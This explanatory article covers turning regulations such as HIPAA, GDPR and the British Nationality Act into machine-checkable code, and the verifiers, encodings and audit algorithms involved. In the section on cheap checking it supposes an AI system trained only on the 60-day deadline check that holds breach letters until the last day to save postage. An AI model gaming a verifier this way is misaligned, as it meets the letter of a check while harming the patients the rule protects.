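# Machine-Checkable Rules for Regulated Fields, and Oversight When AI Meets Them Faster Than People Can Audit

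## What does it take for a machine to check a regulation?

Machine-checkable rules are laws, guidelines and billing requirements written so that a computer can decide whether a piece of work complies. Interest in them has grown as AI systems take on work in medicine, insurance, finance and other regulated fields, where someone has to establish that the work is lawful. Legislators and agencies wrote most of the rules in these fields for people to read and apply. One sentence of American health-privacy law illustrates how much of that text a computer can apply.

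Regulations under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, set out what a hospital, insurer or other "covered entity" must do after a breach, which means roughly that someone has seen, taken or disclosed patients' records without permission. One provision, 45 CFR 164.404(b), requires the entity to notify each affected patient "without unreasonable delay and in no case later than 60 calendar days" after discovering the breach. *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* gives the current text in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

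A computer can check the 60-day limit by subtracting one date from another. If *d* is the day of discovery and *n* is the day of the notice, the notice passes when *n* − *d* ≤ 60. Everyone who runs the calculation gets the same answer, and one machine can run it on millions of notices.

The phrase "without unreasonable delay" gives no number of days for a program to check. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed the regulation in 2013, commenters asked it to clarify which delays it would consider reasonable. HHS replied that such decisions are "fact specific", and that relevant factors may include the nature of the breach, the number of people affected and the entity's resources. The reply is available in *HIPAA Regulations*, a reference page by the law firm Bricker Graydon. HHS attached no weights or thresholds to these factors and left the wording unchanged.

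An entity has to meet both requirements. HHS made this clear in its original explanation in the Federal Register (2009), the government's official journal of new rules, where it called the 60 days "an outer limit". In its example, an entity has everything it needs for the letters by day 10 but waits until day 60 to send them. That delay is unreasonable and breaks the regulation, but the program passes it because the subtraction gives 60.

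### Specifications, verifiers and false passes

Lawyers would call the 60-day limit a rule, because it sets the test in advance, and "without unreasonable delay" a standard, because it leaves the test to later judgement. Legal theorists say the standard's wording has open texture, meaning that some delays are clearly reasonable, some are clearly unreasonable, and only judgement can settle the rest.

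Any check starts from a specification, a statement of what counts as acceptable work, precise enough to test against. A verifier is any procedure that takes a piece of work and returns pass, fail or a score. An encoding is a version of a legal or clinical text written in a language a computer can run. The subtraction above encodes half of one sentence. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, opened a consultation in 2026 on governments publishing official encodings of their laws. Under its proposal, the legal text stays binding and unchanged, so the encoding is wrong wherever the two disagree.

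A verifier gives a false pass when it accepts work that breaks the rule, as the subtraction program does with the letters that sat finished for 50 days. A verifier is sound if it never gives a false pass relative to its own specification. The subtraction program is sound because its specification contains only the 60-day limit, and it rejects every later notice. But a sound verifier can still misjudge the law in every case that its specification leaves out.

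Specifications also differ in how exact they are. A formal specification uses a language with fixed meanings, so every case it describes has one correct answer. Other specifications are only verifiable, meaning that a checker can follow some procedure to reach a usable verdict, though nobody could write the test down in logic. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei points out that the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. The layperson doesn't need a formal definition of "works" to do this.

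A statement can also be exact even though no general procedure can check it in every case. One example is "This program eventually stops, whatever input it receives," which no procedure can decide for every program.

People can verify much regulated work even when its requirements aren't formal. The breach letter, for example, must be in plain language, which HHS explained in 2009 as an appropriate reading level, clear language and syntax, and no extraneous material. Two experienced readers could well agree on whether a letter meets that description, even though neither could turn it into a formula.

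### Kinds of verifier, from strongest to weakest

A formal proof gives the most assurance. If a hospital uses software to schedule its breach letters, a proof can establish that the software schedules the letter no later than day 60 for every possible discovery date, including dates nobody has thought to test. The proof needs a formal specification and a mathematical description of the software and of anything outside it that the specification mentions.

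*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, calls this outside description a world model. Any guarantee holds only relative to that model. The paper calculates that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps with a 1% chance of error at each, that lower bound is about 37%, even if the proof is flawless.

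An executable rule, such as the subtraction, applies encoded conditions to one case at a time. It needs the encoding and a record with the right fields filled in. A pass guarantees only that this case, as recorded, meets the encoded conditions, so someone has to run the program again for each new case.

A test suite tries a system on chosen cases whose right answers are already known. A tester could feed the scheduling software 500 invented breaches, some of them spanning a leap day, and compare its dates with the correct ones. Applying the result beyond those 500 cases means assuming that future cases will resemble them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.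 Tests are least reliable when people deliberately look for untested cases. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release, according to the same paper.

In model grading, a language model scores the work against a rubric, a list of criteria with points that experts have written. This method suits the plain-language duty, because the rubric can give points for reading level, sentence structure and the absence of padding. It requires a rubric, a capable model and a sample of letters that experts have already graded. Without that sample, nobody knows how reliable the score is. A pass then gives statistical assurance, based on how often the model agreed with the experts on letters like those in the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety they could provide, and they place a natural-language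 specification that a black-box AI system interprets at level 2.

Level 1 on that scale is a pool of human judges who go by their intuitions and preferences. Human judgement needs evidence, time and a competent person, and another competent person might disagree. But it is the only kind of verifier here with the authority to settle the whole sentence. An official or a judge can decide whether a delay was unreasonable, and a program would have to predict that decision. The scale ranks verifiers by the assurance they give relative to a specification, and those that rank highest can check the least of the law.

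At level 4 of the same scale, a specification combines logic at the top with trained neural networks for concepts that people cannot easily define. A breach-notice checker of this kind would do the subtraction itself and use a trained model to judge "unreasonable delay". Its verdict on the full sentence would be no more reliable than the model's judgment of that phrase.

### Three gaps behind a passing result

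Even a sound verifier can pass work it should not. The regulation's text may not capture its purpose, the encoding may not match the text, or the record the verifier checks may not match reality.

A gap between a regulation's purpose and its text lets work satisfy the words but miss the purpose. HHS justified the 60-day limit in 2009 by saying that a longer wait could substantially increase the risk of harm and leave people less able to protect themselves. HIPAA Path's *Premise Health*, an article on a compliance website, describes a case from November 2026 in which the limit did little to prevent such a wait. An employee of Premise Health, which runs more than 800 wellness centres, began taking personal and medical data around March 26. The company learned of it on September 18 and dated its letters November 6, which was within the limit at 49 days after discovery, but 225 days after the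 misuse began. According to filings in three states alone, 112,033 people were affected.

The regulation partly addresses this problem by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the entity would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence", so a careless entity's 60 days may start earlier than it thinks. But "reasonable diligence" is another standard, and applying it takes the kind of judgement that the 60-day limit avoids. The public record does not establish whether Premise Health violated any requirement.

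A program can depart from a regulation's text by leaving out a phrase such as "without unreasonable delay", but it can also get the checkable parts wrong. Section 164.412 requires an entity to hold back a notice if a law enforcement official states that it would impede a criminal investigation. A program that lacks this exception will fail an entity for obeying the law. Adding the exception takes one line of code, but the programmer has to make a legal decision about how the hold and the 60 days combine, because the section gives no formula. Suppose a written request runs from day 20 to day 80. If the hold stops the clock, the notices are due by day 120. If it only postpones a deadline that has meanwhile passed, they are due as soon as the hold ends on day 80.

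Encodings also go out of date. HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their own records, and entities have had 30 days to supply them. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that a new regulation cuts this to 15 calendar days and adds a standard, "as soon as practicable". According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the regulation takes effect on January 19, 2027, and entities have a further 180 days to comply. Once that period ends, any program that still applies the 30-day limit will wrongly pass responses that take 16 to 30 days.

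A verifier reads what someone entered in a database, which may not match what happened. Under the regulation, the notification period starts when any member of the workforce, other than the culprit, first knows of the incident. HHS has rejected requests to start it when the investigation ends. Suppose a billing clerk notices something wrong on March 1, the privacy office opens a file on March 20, and the letters go out on May 10. If someone enters the file's opening date as the discovery date, the program counts 51 days and passes the notice, though the true count is 70. The entity that keeps this record must also prove it made every required notification, so it has a reason to keep good records but also to prefer the later date.

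A formal proof closes none of these gaps. It ties a system to an encoding, and all three lie outside that tie.

### Why cheap checking matters for AI

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Wei points out, however, that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet proposed in one sentence may take years to test.

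People can shift this balance by doing some of the work beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases spares a programmer from reading every line of a submission. Similarly, once lawyers and programmers have encoded a regulation, each later check takes almost no effort apart from keeping the encoding up to date.

Checks that are easy to run matter for AI because developers can train a model by letting it make many attempts and rewarding those that pass. Wei calls the consequence "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training works best on tasks where everyone agrees on which answers are good, checks take seconds and can be run in bulk, the results closely track quality, and answers can be ranked. As evidence, Wei says that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that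 AI has since solved them. But these benchmarks are a selected sample, as Wei implies by remarking that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so they provide little evidence about how AI would fare on the tasks they leave out.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly expect AI to take over measurable work first, whatever prestige or training that work used to require. In their economic model, computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They attribute the early commercial success of chat, images and short pieces of code to people being able to check such output in seconds.

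In regulated fields, that would put whatever people can specify first. The 60-day check is an attractive target for training because its answer is beyond dispute and a computer can produce it instantly and in bulk. But it is a poor measure of quality, since letters sent on day 10, as soon as they are ready, get the same pass as letters that sit finished until day 60. A system trained on this check alone would learn to meet the deadline, and if holding letters back saved the hospital a little money on postage, nothing in the training would stop it from sending them all on the last day.

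## How is a law turned into code, and which parts resist?

The 60-day limit takes one subtraction to check, but few legal provisions are that self-contained. Most contain a duty with conditions and exceptions, and rely on definitions found elsewhere. The code has to reproduce all of this. The idea of expressing law in a formal language goes back at least to 1957, when Layman Allen proposed using symbolic logic to draft and interpret legal documents. Governments now pursue it under the name "rules as code".

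### A statute as a logic program

The best-known early encoding of a law covers the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how the team turned about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into some 500 rules. Sadri, then a student, translated the text in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help.

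The rules are in the logic behind Prolog, a programming language in which a rule has the form "A if B and C". Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the UK a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there at the time. As a rule, this becomes roughly:

- *x* becomes a citizen on date *y* if
- *x* was born in the UK on *y*, and
- the Act was in force on *y*, and
- some parent of *x* was a citizen or settled in the UK on *y*.

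Prolog answers questions by working backwards. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule that concludes someone is a citizen and tries to prove each of its conditions. "Settled" is defined by its own rules, taken from section 50, so the program replaces the word with the conditions in those rules. It continues until it reaches plain facts, such as a date of birth, which it asks the user to supply. It can then list every rule it used, so a reader can trace the answer back to the Act.

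Exceptions are harder to encode because the program must handle missing information. Section 11(1) made certain people citizens on the day the Act took effect, subject to an exception in section 11(2). The team added a condition to the rule for section 11(1): *not* (section 11(2) prevents *x* from becoming a citizen). Prolog treats a "not" condition as satisfied when every attempt to prove the statement inside it fails, which logicians call negation as failure. So if the program can't prove that the exception covers a person, it treats that person as not covered.

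The same assumption would give the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A program that assumes parents don't qualify unless their status is proven would deny citizenship to every baby whose parents are unknown, so the team had to rewrite the condition to grant it. Anyone encoding an exception therefore has to work out which outcome the law requires when the facts are unknown.

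The team also had to keep changing earlier rules as it encoded later sections of the Act. It started with the simple relation "*x* is a parent of *y*". But the Act counts a man as the father of only his legitimate children, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry later. The relation therefore needed a date, and the team had to change every rule that mentioned a parent. Sergot and colleagues compare the finished encoding to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A computer can rigorously derive conclusions from the axioms, but no equally rigorous method can show that the axioms are right.

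### Duties, exceptions and overrides

The Nationality Act mostly defines a status, whereas much regulation imposes duties. A program that checks duties has to distinguish what someone must do from what they did. Defeasible deontic logic does this by marking what is obligatory [O], permitted [P] or forbidden [F]. "Defeasible" means that one rule can override another, which is how the logic handles exceptions.

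A short example comes from Australia's consumer code for telecoms companies, which Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used as their test material. A company may close a customer's complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). Leaving out (d) and (e), which work like (c), the encoding is:

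- r1: complaint ⇒ [O] not close
- r2: complaint, consent ⇒ [P] close
- r3: complaint, complied with (c) ⇒ [P] close
- r2 > r1 and r3 > r1

The arrow means "normally leads to", and the last line ranks the rules. To prove a conclusion, the program needs a supporting rule whose conditions hold. For every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, it must then show that the rule doesn't apply or find a higher-ranked rule that defeats it.

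Suppose a company closes a complaint because the customer has stopped replying. Only r1 applies, so the company has broken the code. If the customer had consented, both r1 and r2 would apply, and r2 would override r1. Without the ranking, the program could prove neither conclusion. Because the default and its exceptions are separate, if the code later allows another ground for closing complaints, a programmer can add one rule and one ranking without changing r1.

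Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits the same pattern. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) treats it as a standing ban on processing personal data. Stronger rules override the ban if the person consents, or if the processing is necessary for a contract or to protect someone's vital interests.

Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented in 2021, builds defaults and exceptions into ordinary programming. They designed it for laws that mostly describe a calculation, such as French tax and benefit law. A Catala file places the code for each article of a statute next to the article's text, so a lawyer and a programmer can review them together. The programmer defines a base case, such as the standard amount of a benefit, and labels later definitions as exceptions to it. If two exceptions apply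 at once and neither has priority, the program reports an error instead of choosing one. While encoding French family benefits, the designers found a bug in the government's software.

### Language models as encoders

Encoding by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. They tested whether language models could do the work on 22 passages of the telecoms code that deal with complaints, comparing the results with 52 rules written by experts. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code wrote 45 rules, of which 36 (80%) fully matched the experts' rules. Those 36 matches covered 69% of the expert encoding.

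The scoring was somewhat harsh, since it counted a valid rule as an error if the experts had left it out. Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4o. But no model could match every expert, because experts encode the same law differently. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules corresponded in meaning. After the coders agreed on a common set of terms, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. An encoding that matches an expert's therefore reflects one reading of the law, and only a court can settle which reading is correct.

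Some of the models' mistakes are hard to notice because the code still runs. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (Zin, Wehnert and colleagues, 2026), a customised version of ChatGPT-5 turned GDPR Article 6 into if-then rules and a program, and legal experts compared both with the text. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and one factor in judging this is whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. The model treated this factor as decisive because it had dropped the words "inter alia" ("among other things"). It also limited "vital interests" to threats to life or physical integrity, although the experts thought the term could cover private property. The study covers one article and one prompt, so it shows what kinds of error occur but not how often.

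Both of those mistakes would make a program reject lawful processing. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes one that would make a program approve unlawful processing. In its invented case, a German manufacturer hires an outside provider to assess its machine operators' health. The manufacturer then asks for the workers' anxiety scores and medication use for its own personnel department. The GDPR allows health professionals to process such data for occupational medicine. The model applied this exception to the whole assessment programme instead of to each organisation separately, so it approved the employer's use too. The encoding was consistent and had passed a round of scoring by other models before human reviewers found the error.

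Nguyen and colleagues report that models do well when a right or duty depends on an explicit list of conditions, but do worse with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that consist of failing to act.

### Code-as-Auditor

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, divide the work between two language models. GPT-5 turns each provision into code once, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answers factual questions about each case. The code for a provision has three parts:

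- The applicability condition determines whether the provision covers the case.
- The compliance condition determines whether the party has done what the provision requires.
- The effect changes how other provisions apply, for example by lifting a consent requirement when an exception holds.

The program reports a violation when the applicability condition is true and the compliance condition is false.

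Both conditions draw on a checklist of yes-or-no questions that different provisions can share. For each case, the system splits every question into who had to act, what they had to do, when and where. Kim and colleagues take this division from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. The small model answers true, false or, if the record doesn't contain the answer, "none".

One case under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) depended on when an agency disclosed its outsourcing. In June 2020 the agency outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images to 24 companies, and on October 20, 2021 it published the details on its website. The Act requires that people be able to look up such details at any time. A language model on its own concluded that the agency had complied, because it had published them. Code-as-Auditor's checklist included whether the agency had disclosed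 the details in June 2020. It had not, so the program reported a violation.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on three laws, with test cases that included 406 real decisions by the Korean privacy regulator. They measured performance by F1, which combines recall (*R*, the share of real violations that a system finds) with precision (*P*, the share of its reported violations that are real). F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

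| Law | Cross-references per article | F1, best rival method | F1, Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.61 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 0.80 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Korean PIPA | 1.12 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

Code-as-Auditor's lead over the best rival grows from 3.1 points on the AI Act to 12.3 on the Korean law, which has the most cross-references per article, but the scores themselves fall. On the Korean cases, it found 80% of violations with an F1 of 55.3. That implies a precision of about 42%, so more than half of the violations it reported were false alarms. When the researchers asked the small model directly for a verdict, it found 87.5% of violations, but fewer than one in five of its reports were right. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms.

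The advantage is also smaller against strong models. On two American tests, Code-as-Auditor beat the best general-purpose model by 1.3 points on telemarketing rules and 1.4 points on tax law. The tax lead is smaller than the variation between Code-as-Auditor's own runs. The method's main benefit is that a small, cheap model can perform about as well as a large one, with reasoning that people can inspect.

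If the record doesn't settle a condition, the program assumes there was no violation, on the principle that the accuser bears the burden of proof. It can't distinguish a fact that nobody recorded from one that the small model overlooked, so either can lead to a false pass. Kim and colleagues suggest sending unanswered questions to a reviewer. They also acknowledge that their system's checks on its own code show that the code is well formed, but not that it preserves the law's meaning. Other systems that use models to grade encodings, such as the one in *De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026), have the same problem.

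### Building rules in Singapore

*ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks three-dimensional computer models of buildings. The team, at Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, tests its encodings of building rules against verdicts from experts. The experts first rewrite a rule as plain-language steps, then label the relevant parts of two building models with the correct verdicts, one for training and one for a final test.

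One AI agent plans the program, another writes it, and a third runs it on the training building and reports where its verdicts differ from the experts'. They repeat this cycle until every verdict matches the experts', up to 30 times.

One of the rules requires parking spaces to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. It is harder to check than the 60-day limit because it doesn't specify how to measure a space. Some designers record the dimensions as a property, which may be out of date. Others draw only the painted lines, which may not enclose an area. Anand and colleagues compare four ways to measure a space. Each gives wrong results for some designs, and all four fail when a column juts into the space.

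A more precise rule would need terms from computational geometry that building experts may not understand. Those experts know what the rule is for but may then be unable to inspect the program, and the programmer may not be able to judge whether it serves that purpose.

For ten rules, Anand and colleagues took all the building elements labelled by either the program or the experts and measured the share to which both gave the same label. A single agent given only the rule averaged 47% across four language models. ARCHER raised this to 85%. GPT-5.5 reached 97.6% at $4.59 per rule, and DeepSeek-v4-flash, which an organisation can host in its own cloud, reached 95.4% at $1.20. A model small enough to run on one local machine reached only 56%.

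These costs don't include the experts' time for writing the steps and labelling the buildings. The test buildings were also variations on the training ones, so accuracy could be lower on designs that differ more. Even at 97.6% accuracy, the program mislabels or misses about one element in 40.

### What resists encoding

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why some of this difficulty is permanent. In his example, a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but less clearly covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture" and argued that lawmakers can't avoid it, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled what they want in cases they never imagined. A longer list of banned vehicles would settle more cases, but new ones would still arise.

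A program can still decide the clear cases. Another Korean provision requires organisations to tell people about a data breach "without delay". In one case, the police told an organisation about a breach, and it notified people four months later, shortly after receiving the results of an investigation. GPT-5 misjudged the case, while Code-as-Auditor counted from the police report and found a violation. Four months is too long on any sensible reading, but the program would have no such basis for judging a six-day wait.

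Some vagueness is deliberate, as with HHS's decision to keep "without unreasonable delay". The Nationality Act lets a minister extend one twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, if he "thinks fit". Sergot and colleagues encoded this as two rules, one with the ordinary limit and one with the longer limit, which applies only if the minister allows it. Their program records who decides and what follows from the decision. If it also predicted the decision, it would take away discretion that Parliament gave the minister.

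Cross-references cause a different problem, which more work can usually fix. In the telecoms example, r3 depends on whether the company has complied with clause (c). The models that Horner and colleagues tested wrote this condition, but their encoding of clause (c) never produced a fact that could satisfy it. The exception could therefore never apply, and the program would wrongly classify a company that had relied on it as non-compliant.

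In *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026) describe a New York Stock Exchange rule that allows certain bond orders to be executed only in the "Core Bond Trading Session". Their system marks the rule as untestable because the rule doesn't state the session's hours. Someone could look up those hours, but not the number of days in an "unreasonable delay". Across 19 financial documents, the system classed 77.6% of requirements as suitable for automated testing. The share is probably lower for rules about care or fairness, since trading rules contain many prices, quantities and times.

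Provisions can also conflict. A program can resolve a conflict only if someone has ranked the rules, and a legal text may not rank them. Lawyers have general principles for ranking provisions, such as preferring the more specific one, but they can disagree about which one is more specific. The recent experiments provide little evidence on how well models handle conflicts. Horner and colleagues left out rankings because these seldom arose in their material, and ARCHER treats each rule in isolation.

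### Programmers as lawmakers

Critics object that encoding a law fixes one interpretation of it and gives programmers a power that belongs to legislatures and courts. Basaran and Kohlhase, in *Towards a Flexiformal Legal Domain Model (FlexiLDM)*, list this risk as "governance by computer scientists". They also warn that responsibility could shift from public bodies to private contractors without anyone making clear who is liable.

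The Nationality Act project had to choose a date of citizenship for abandoned babies. The Act treats such a baby as if it met the conditions of section 1(1), which suggests that it becomes a citizen at birth. Nobody knows exactly when the baby was born, so the team used the date someone found it. They call this a reasonable approximation, and it would rarely matter. But if an agency ran the program on every application, these children would become citizens on a date chosen for a programmer's convenience. If a court later preferred the date of birth, it would have to rely on someone to find and change the code.

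Programmers can leave open terms undecided. Sergot and colleagues did this with phrases such as "good character". Their program assumes that the condition holds and attaches it to the answer, so Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". Such a condition is a subjective predicate, because records can't settle it and someone has to judge. ARCHER similarly uses the label MANUAL_CHECK to flag cases for a person to look at. A parking space that measures 10 metres or more in either direction gets this label because it is more likely to be a modelling error than a real space.

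Basaran and Kohlhase make this their general approach. They propose formalising only what a task needs and omitting the terms hardest for a computer, leaving visible room for a person to decide. For breach letters, the program would calculate the delay and then prompt an official to decide whether it was reasonable.

This answers much of the objection, but it depends on someone recognising which terms are open. The model that narrowed "vital interests" replaced the phrase with a definition instead of marking it for a person to decide, so a user of the program would see only a definite answer. Marked inputs also take people's time. If an official has to judge the delay behind every breach letter, automation saves them only the subtraction. Marking a condition also doesn't help if the next system in the chain stores "Peter is a citizen" without the condition.

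### Where governments stand

Governments have mostly run separate experiments so far. In 2020 the OECD's *Cracking the code* argued for publishing rules in a form computers can use, alongside the version for people. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand have since explored different approaches. Basaran and Kohlhase, who call "Law as Code" a buzzword, report that Germany's innovation agency has spent millions of euros on it.

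The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026), which opened in July, starts from the problem that each agency, company and software vendor now translates the same law separately, which duplicates work and can produce conflicting versions. The OECD suggests that states publish one authorised encoding of the law in force, linked to the legal text, for public authorities, courts, businesses and AI systems to share. The encoding would cover exceptions, time limits and discretionary powers, but wouldn't decide individual cases. Parts of the law that call for interpretation or discretion would "remain visible as such", the same answer Basaran and Kohlhase give to the worry about programmers.

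A shared encoding would make errors easier to find, because many users would be testing the same program. But any error they missed would affect all of them, so a hospital that followed the official program exactly could unknowingly break the law.

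## How much of a medical privacy law can a computer check?

HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs when hospitals, insurers and other covered entities may use or disclose patients' records. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates seven of the rule's sections into logic, clause by clause. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) reports that all 84 clauses about disclosures can be expressed in logic, but that 578 of the 881 conditions in those clauses (66%) need a person's judgement.

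The 84 clauses cover only part of the law. DeYoung and colleagues left out provisions that don't regulate particular disclosures. Under one of these, an entity is out of compliance if it "knew of a pattern of activity" by which a recipient of its data broke the agreement between them, so a program has no single message to test. The breach-notice deadline is also outside the seven sections.

### Privacy law as a formula

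The encoding is built from predicates, which are statements with blanks. For example, send(*p*, *r*, *m*) means that *p* sends message *m* to *r*. Each use of a predicate in a formula is an atom, and it becomes true or false once someone fills in the blanks. First-order logic combines atoms with "and", "or" and "not", and with the quantifiers "for every" and "there is some". The top-level rule is roughly:

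- for every sender *p*, recipient *r* and message *m*,
- if send(*p*, *r*, *m*), then
- at least one permitting clause holds, and every restricting clause holds.

One clause lets a hospital disclose records for treatment. Another bars it from disclosing psychotherapy notes without the patient's authorisation, with some exceptions. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) calls permitting clauses positive norms and restricting clauses negative norms. A lawful disclosure needs only one permission but must satisfy every restriction that applies to it.

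A program that checked a rule "for every message" by trying all possible messages would never finish, because there are infinitely many. Garg and colleagues therefore attach a condition such as send(*p*, *r*, *m*) to each quantifier, so that the program only has to look up the messages in the log. This works for 81 of the 84 clauses. In the other three, they treat the whole quantified part as one condition for a person to judge. Time limits, such as the 60-day limit for breach letters, are easier because the program only has to compare two dates.

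One of DeYoung and colleagues' formulas seems to misread the regulation. Section 164.512(i)(1) allows some research without patients' authorisation, and HHS treats it as offering three separate routes: a waiver from a review board, preparation for a study, and research on people who have died. The formula joins the conditions for all three with "and". A study of living patients with a valid waiver would therefore fail, because the formula also requires the patient to be dead and the researcher to state both that the disclosure is solely for preparing research and that it is solely for research on the dead.

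Another formula represents a judgement as a number. Hospitals may send information to funeral directors before a death, "in reasonable anticipation" of it. The encoding allows this within *c* days of the death, but someone still has to choose a reasonable value for *c*.

### One clause and its six conditions

Section 164.512(f)(4) lets a covered entity alert the police to a patient's death if it suspects that a crime caused it. The encoding joins six atoms with "and":

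| Condition | Can a program settle it from the log? |
|---|---|
| The sender is a covered entity | Yes |
| The recipient is a law enforcement official | Yes |
| The patient has died | Yes |
| The message contains protected health information | Only if senders tag their messages |
| The purpose is to alert police to a suspicious death | No |
| The sender suspects that a crime caused the death | No |

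Garg and colleagues call an atom objective if a program can decide it from logs or by calculation, and subjective otherwise. They count three objective and three subjective atoms in this clause, and think better record-keeping could make one of the subjective atoms objective. They publish only these totals, so the table follows their classification of similar conditions in their examples.

The last condition concerns what the hospital's staff believed. The disclosure can be lawful even if the death turns out to be natural, so an autopsy wouldn't show whether the condition was met. The encoding gets the answer from an "oracle", a placeholder for whatever outside source can supply it.

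The clause joins its conditions with "and", so one false atom rules out the permission, while confirming it requires all six to be true. If the hospital sent the message to a journalist, for example, a program could rule out this clause without knowing what anyone suspected. A program working from logs can therefore rule out permissions more easily than it can establish them.

### Auditing a log that keeps growing

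Datta and colleagues argue that a hospital can't enforce these clauses just by blocking messages in advance, because some conditions depend on purposes, beliefs or later events. It also has to audit its log, the record of who sent what to whom and when. The log may leave an atom unknown because the atom needs judgement or concerns the future, because the information is in another organisation's database, or because nobody recorded the event.

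The team's audit algorithm, called *reduce*, handles these gaps by marking each atom true, false or unknown. It works in four steps:

1. Find every event in the log to which the rule applies.
2. For each event, replace the known atoms with "true" or "false" and leave the unknown ones in place.
3. Simplify. "True and X" becomes X, "false and X" becomes false, "true or X" becomes true, and "false or X" becomes X.
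4. Return what remains, called the residual formula, together with the original rule for events not yet in the log.

When the log grows, the algorithm runs again on the residual formula.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital whose records department must answer patients' requests for information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. The log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7, and shows that Alice asked for her medical record on day 3. On the first run, the algorithm finds her request but no reply. Under the residual formula, someone in the records department must send Alice her record by day 33, and an earlier reply must not have been feasible.

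On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message. The second run confirms Bob's role, the recipient and the date, and leaves three conditions for a human auditor:

- Bob's message contains Alice's medical record.
- It wasn't feasible to reply on day 3.
- It wasn't feasible to reply on day 7.

The auditor doesn't have to search the log or work out which parts of the rule apply. The formula also allows for another reply by day 33, in case Bob sent the wrong document. If nobody had replied and the log was complete up to day 33, the program would have reported a violation without human help. The auditor checks feasibility only for days that appear in the log, so day 5 doesn't count unless an entry for it turns up later.

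Garg and colleagues prove that the program always finishes, that the residual formula gives the same verdict as the original rule on any later version of the log, and that this formula contains only atoms the log left unknown. The proofs assume that new entries can fill gaps but never reverse earlier entries. Hospitals do correct their records, and the program would then have to start again from the original rule.

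The algorithm also avoids a mistake that programs often make with missing records. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's medication list to someone who isn't her doctor, and the log shows no consent. If the log is complete, this is a violation. If the consent form could be in another system, the algorithm leaves consent in the residual formula for someone to look up, whereas Code-as-Auditor would pass the disclosure.

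A second paper on the algorithm, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that it ran fast enough for practical use when tested on simulated HIPAA logs. Simulated logs can't show how many questions auditors at a real hospital would still have to answer themselves.

### How much is left for people

With records as they were, only one of the 84 clauses had no subjective atoms. Garg and colleagues estimate that "a slight amount of design effort", such as standardising message formats, could make 402 of the 578 subjective atoms objective. A program could then settle 705 of the 881 atoms (80%), leaving 176 for people. The clauses would divide as follows:

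| Share of a clause's atoms a program could settle | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

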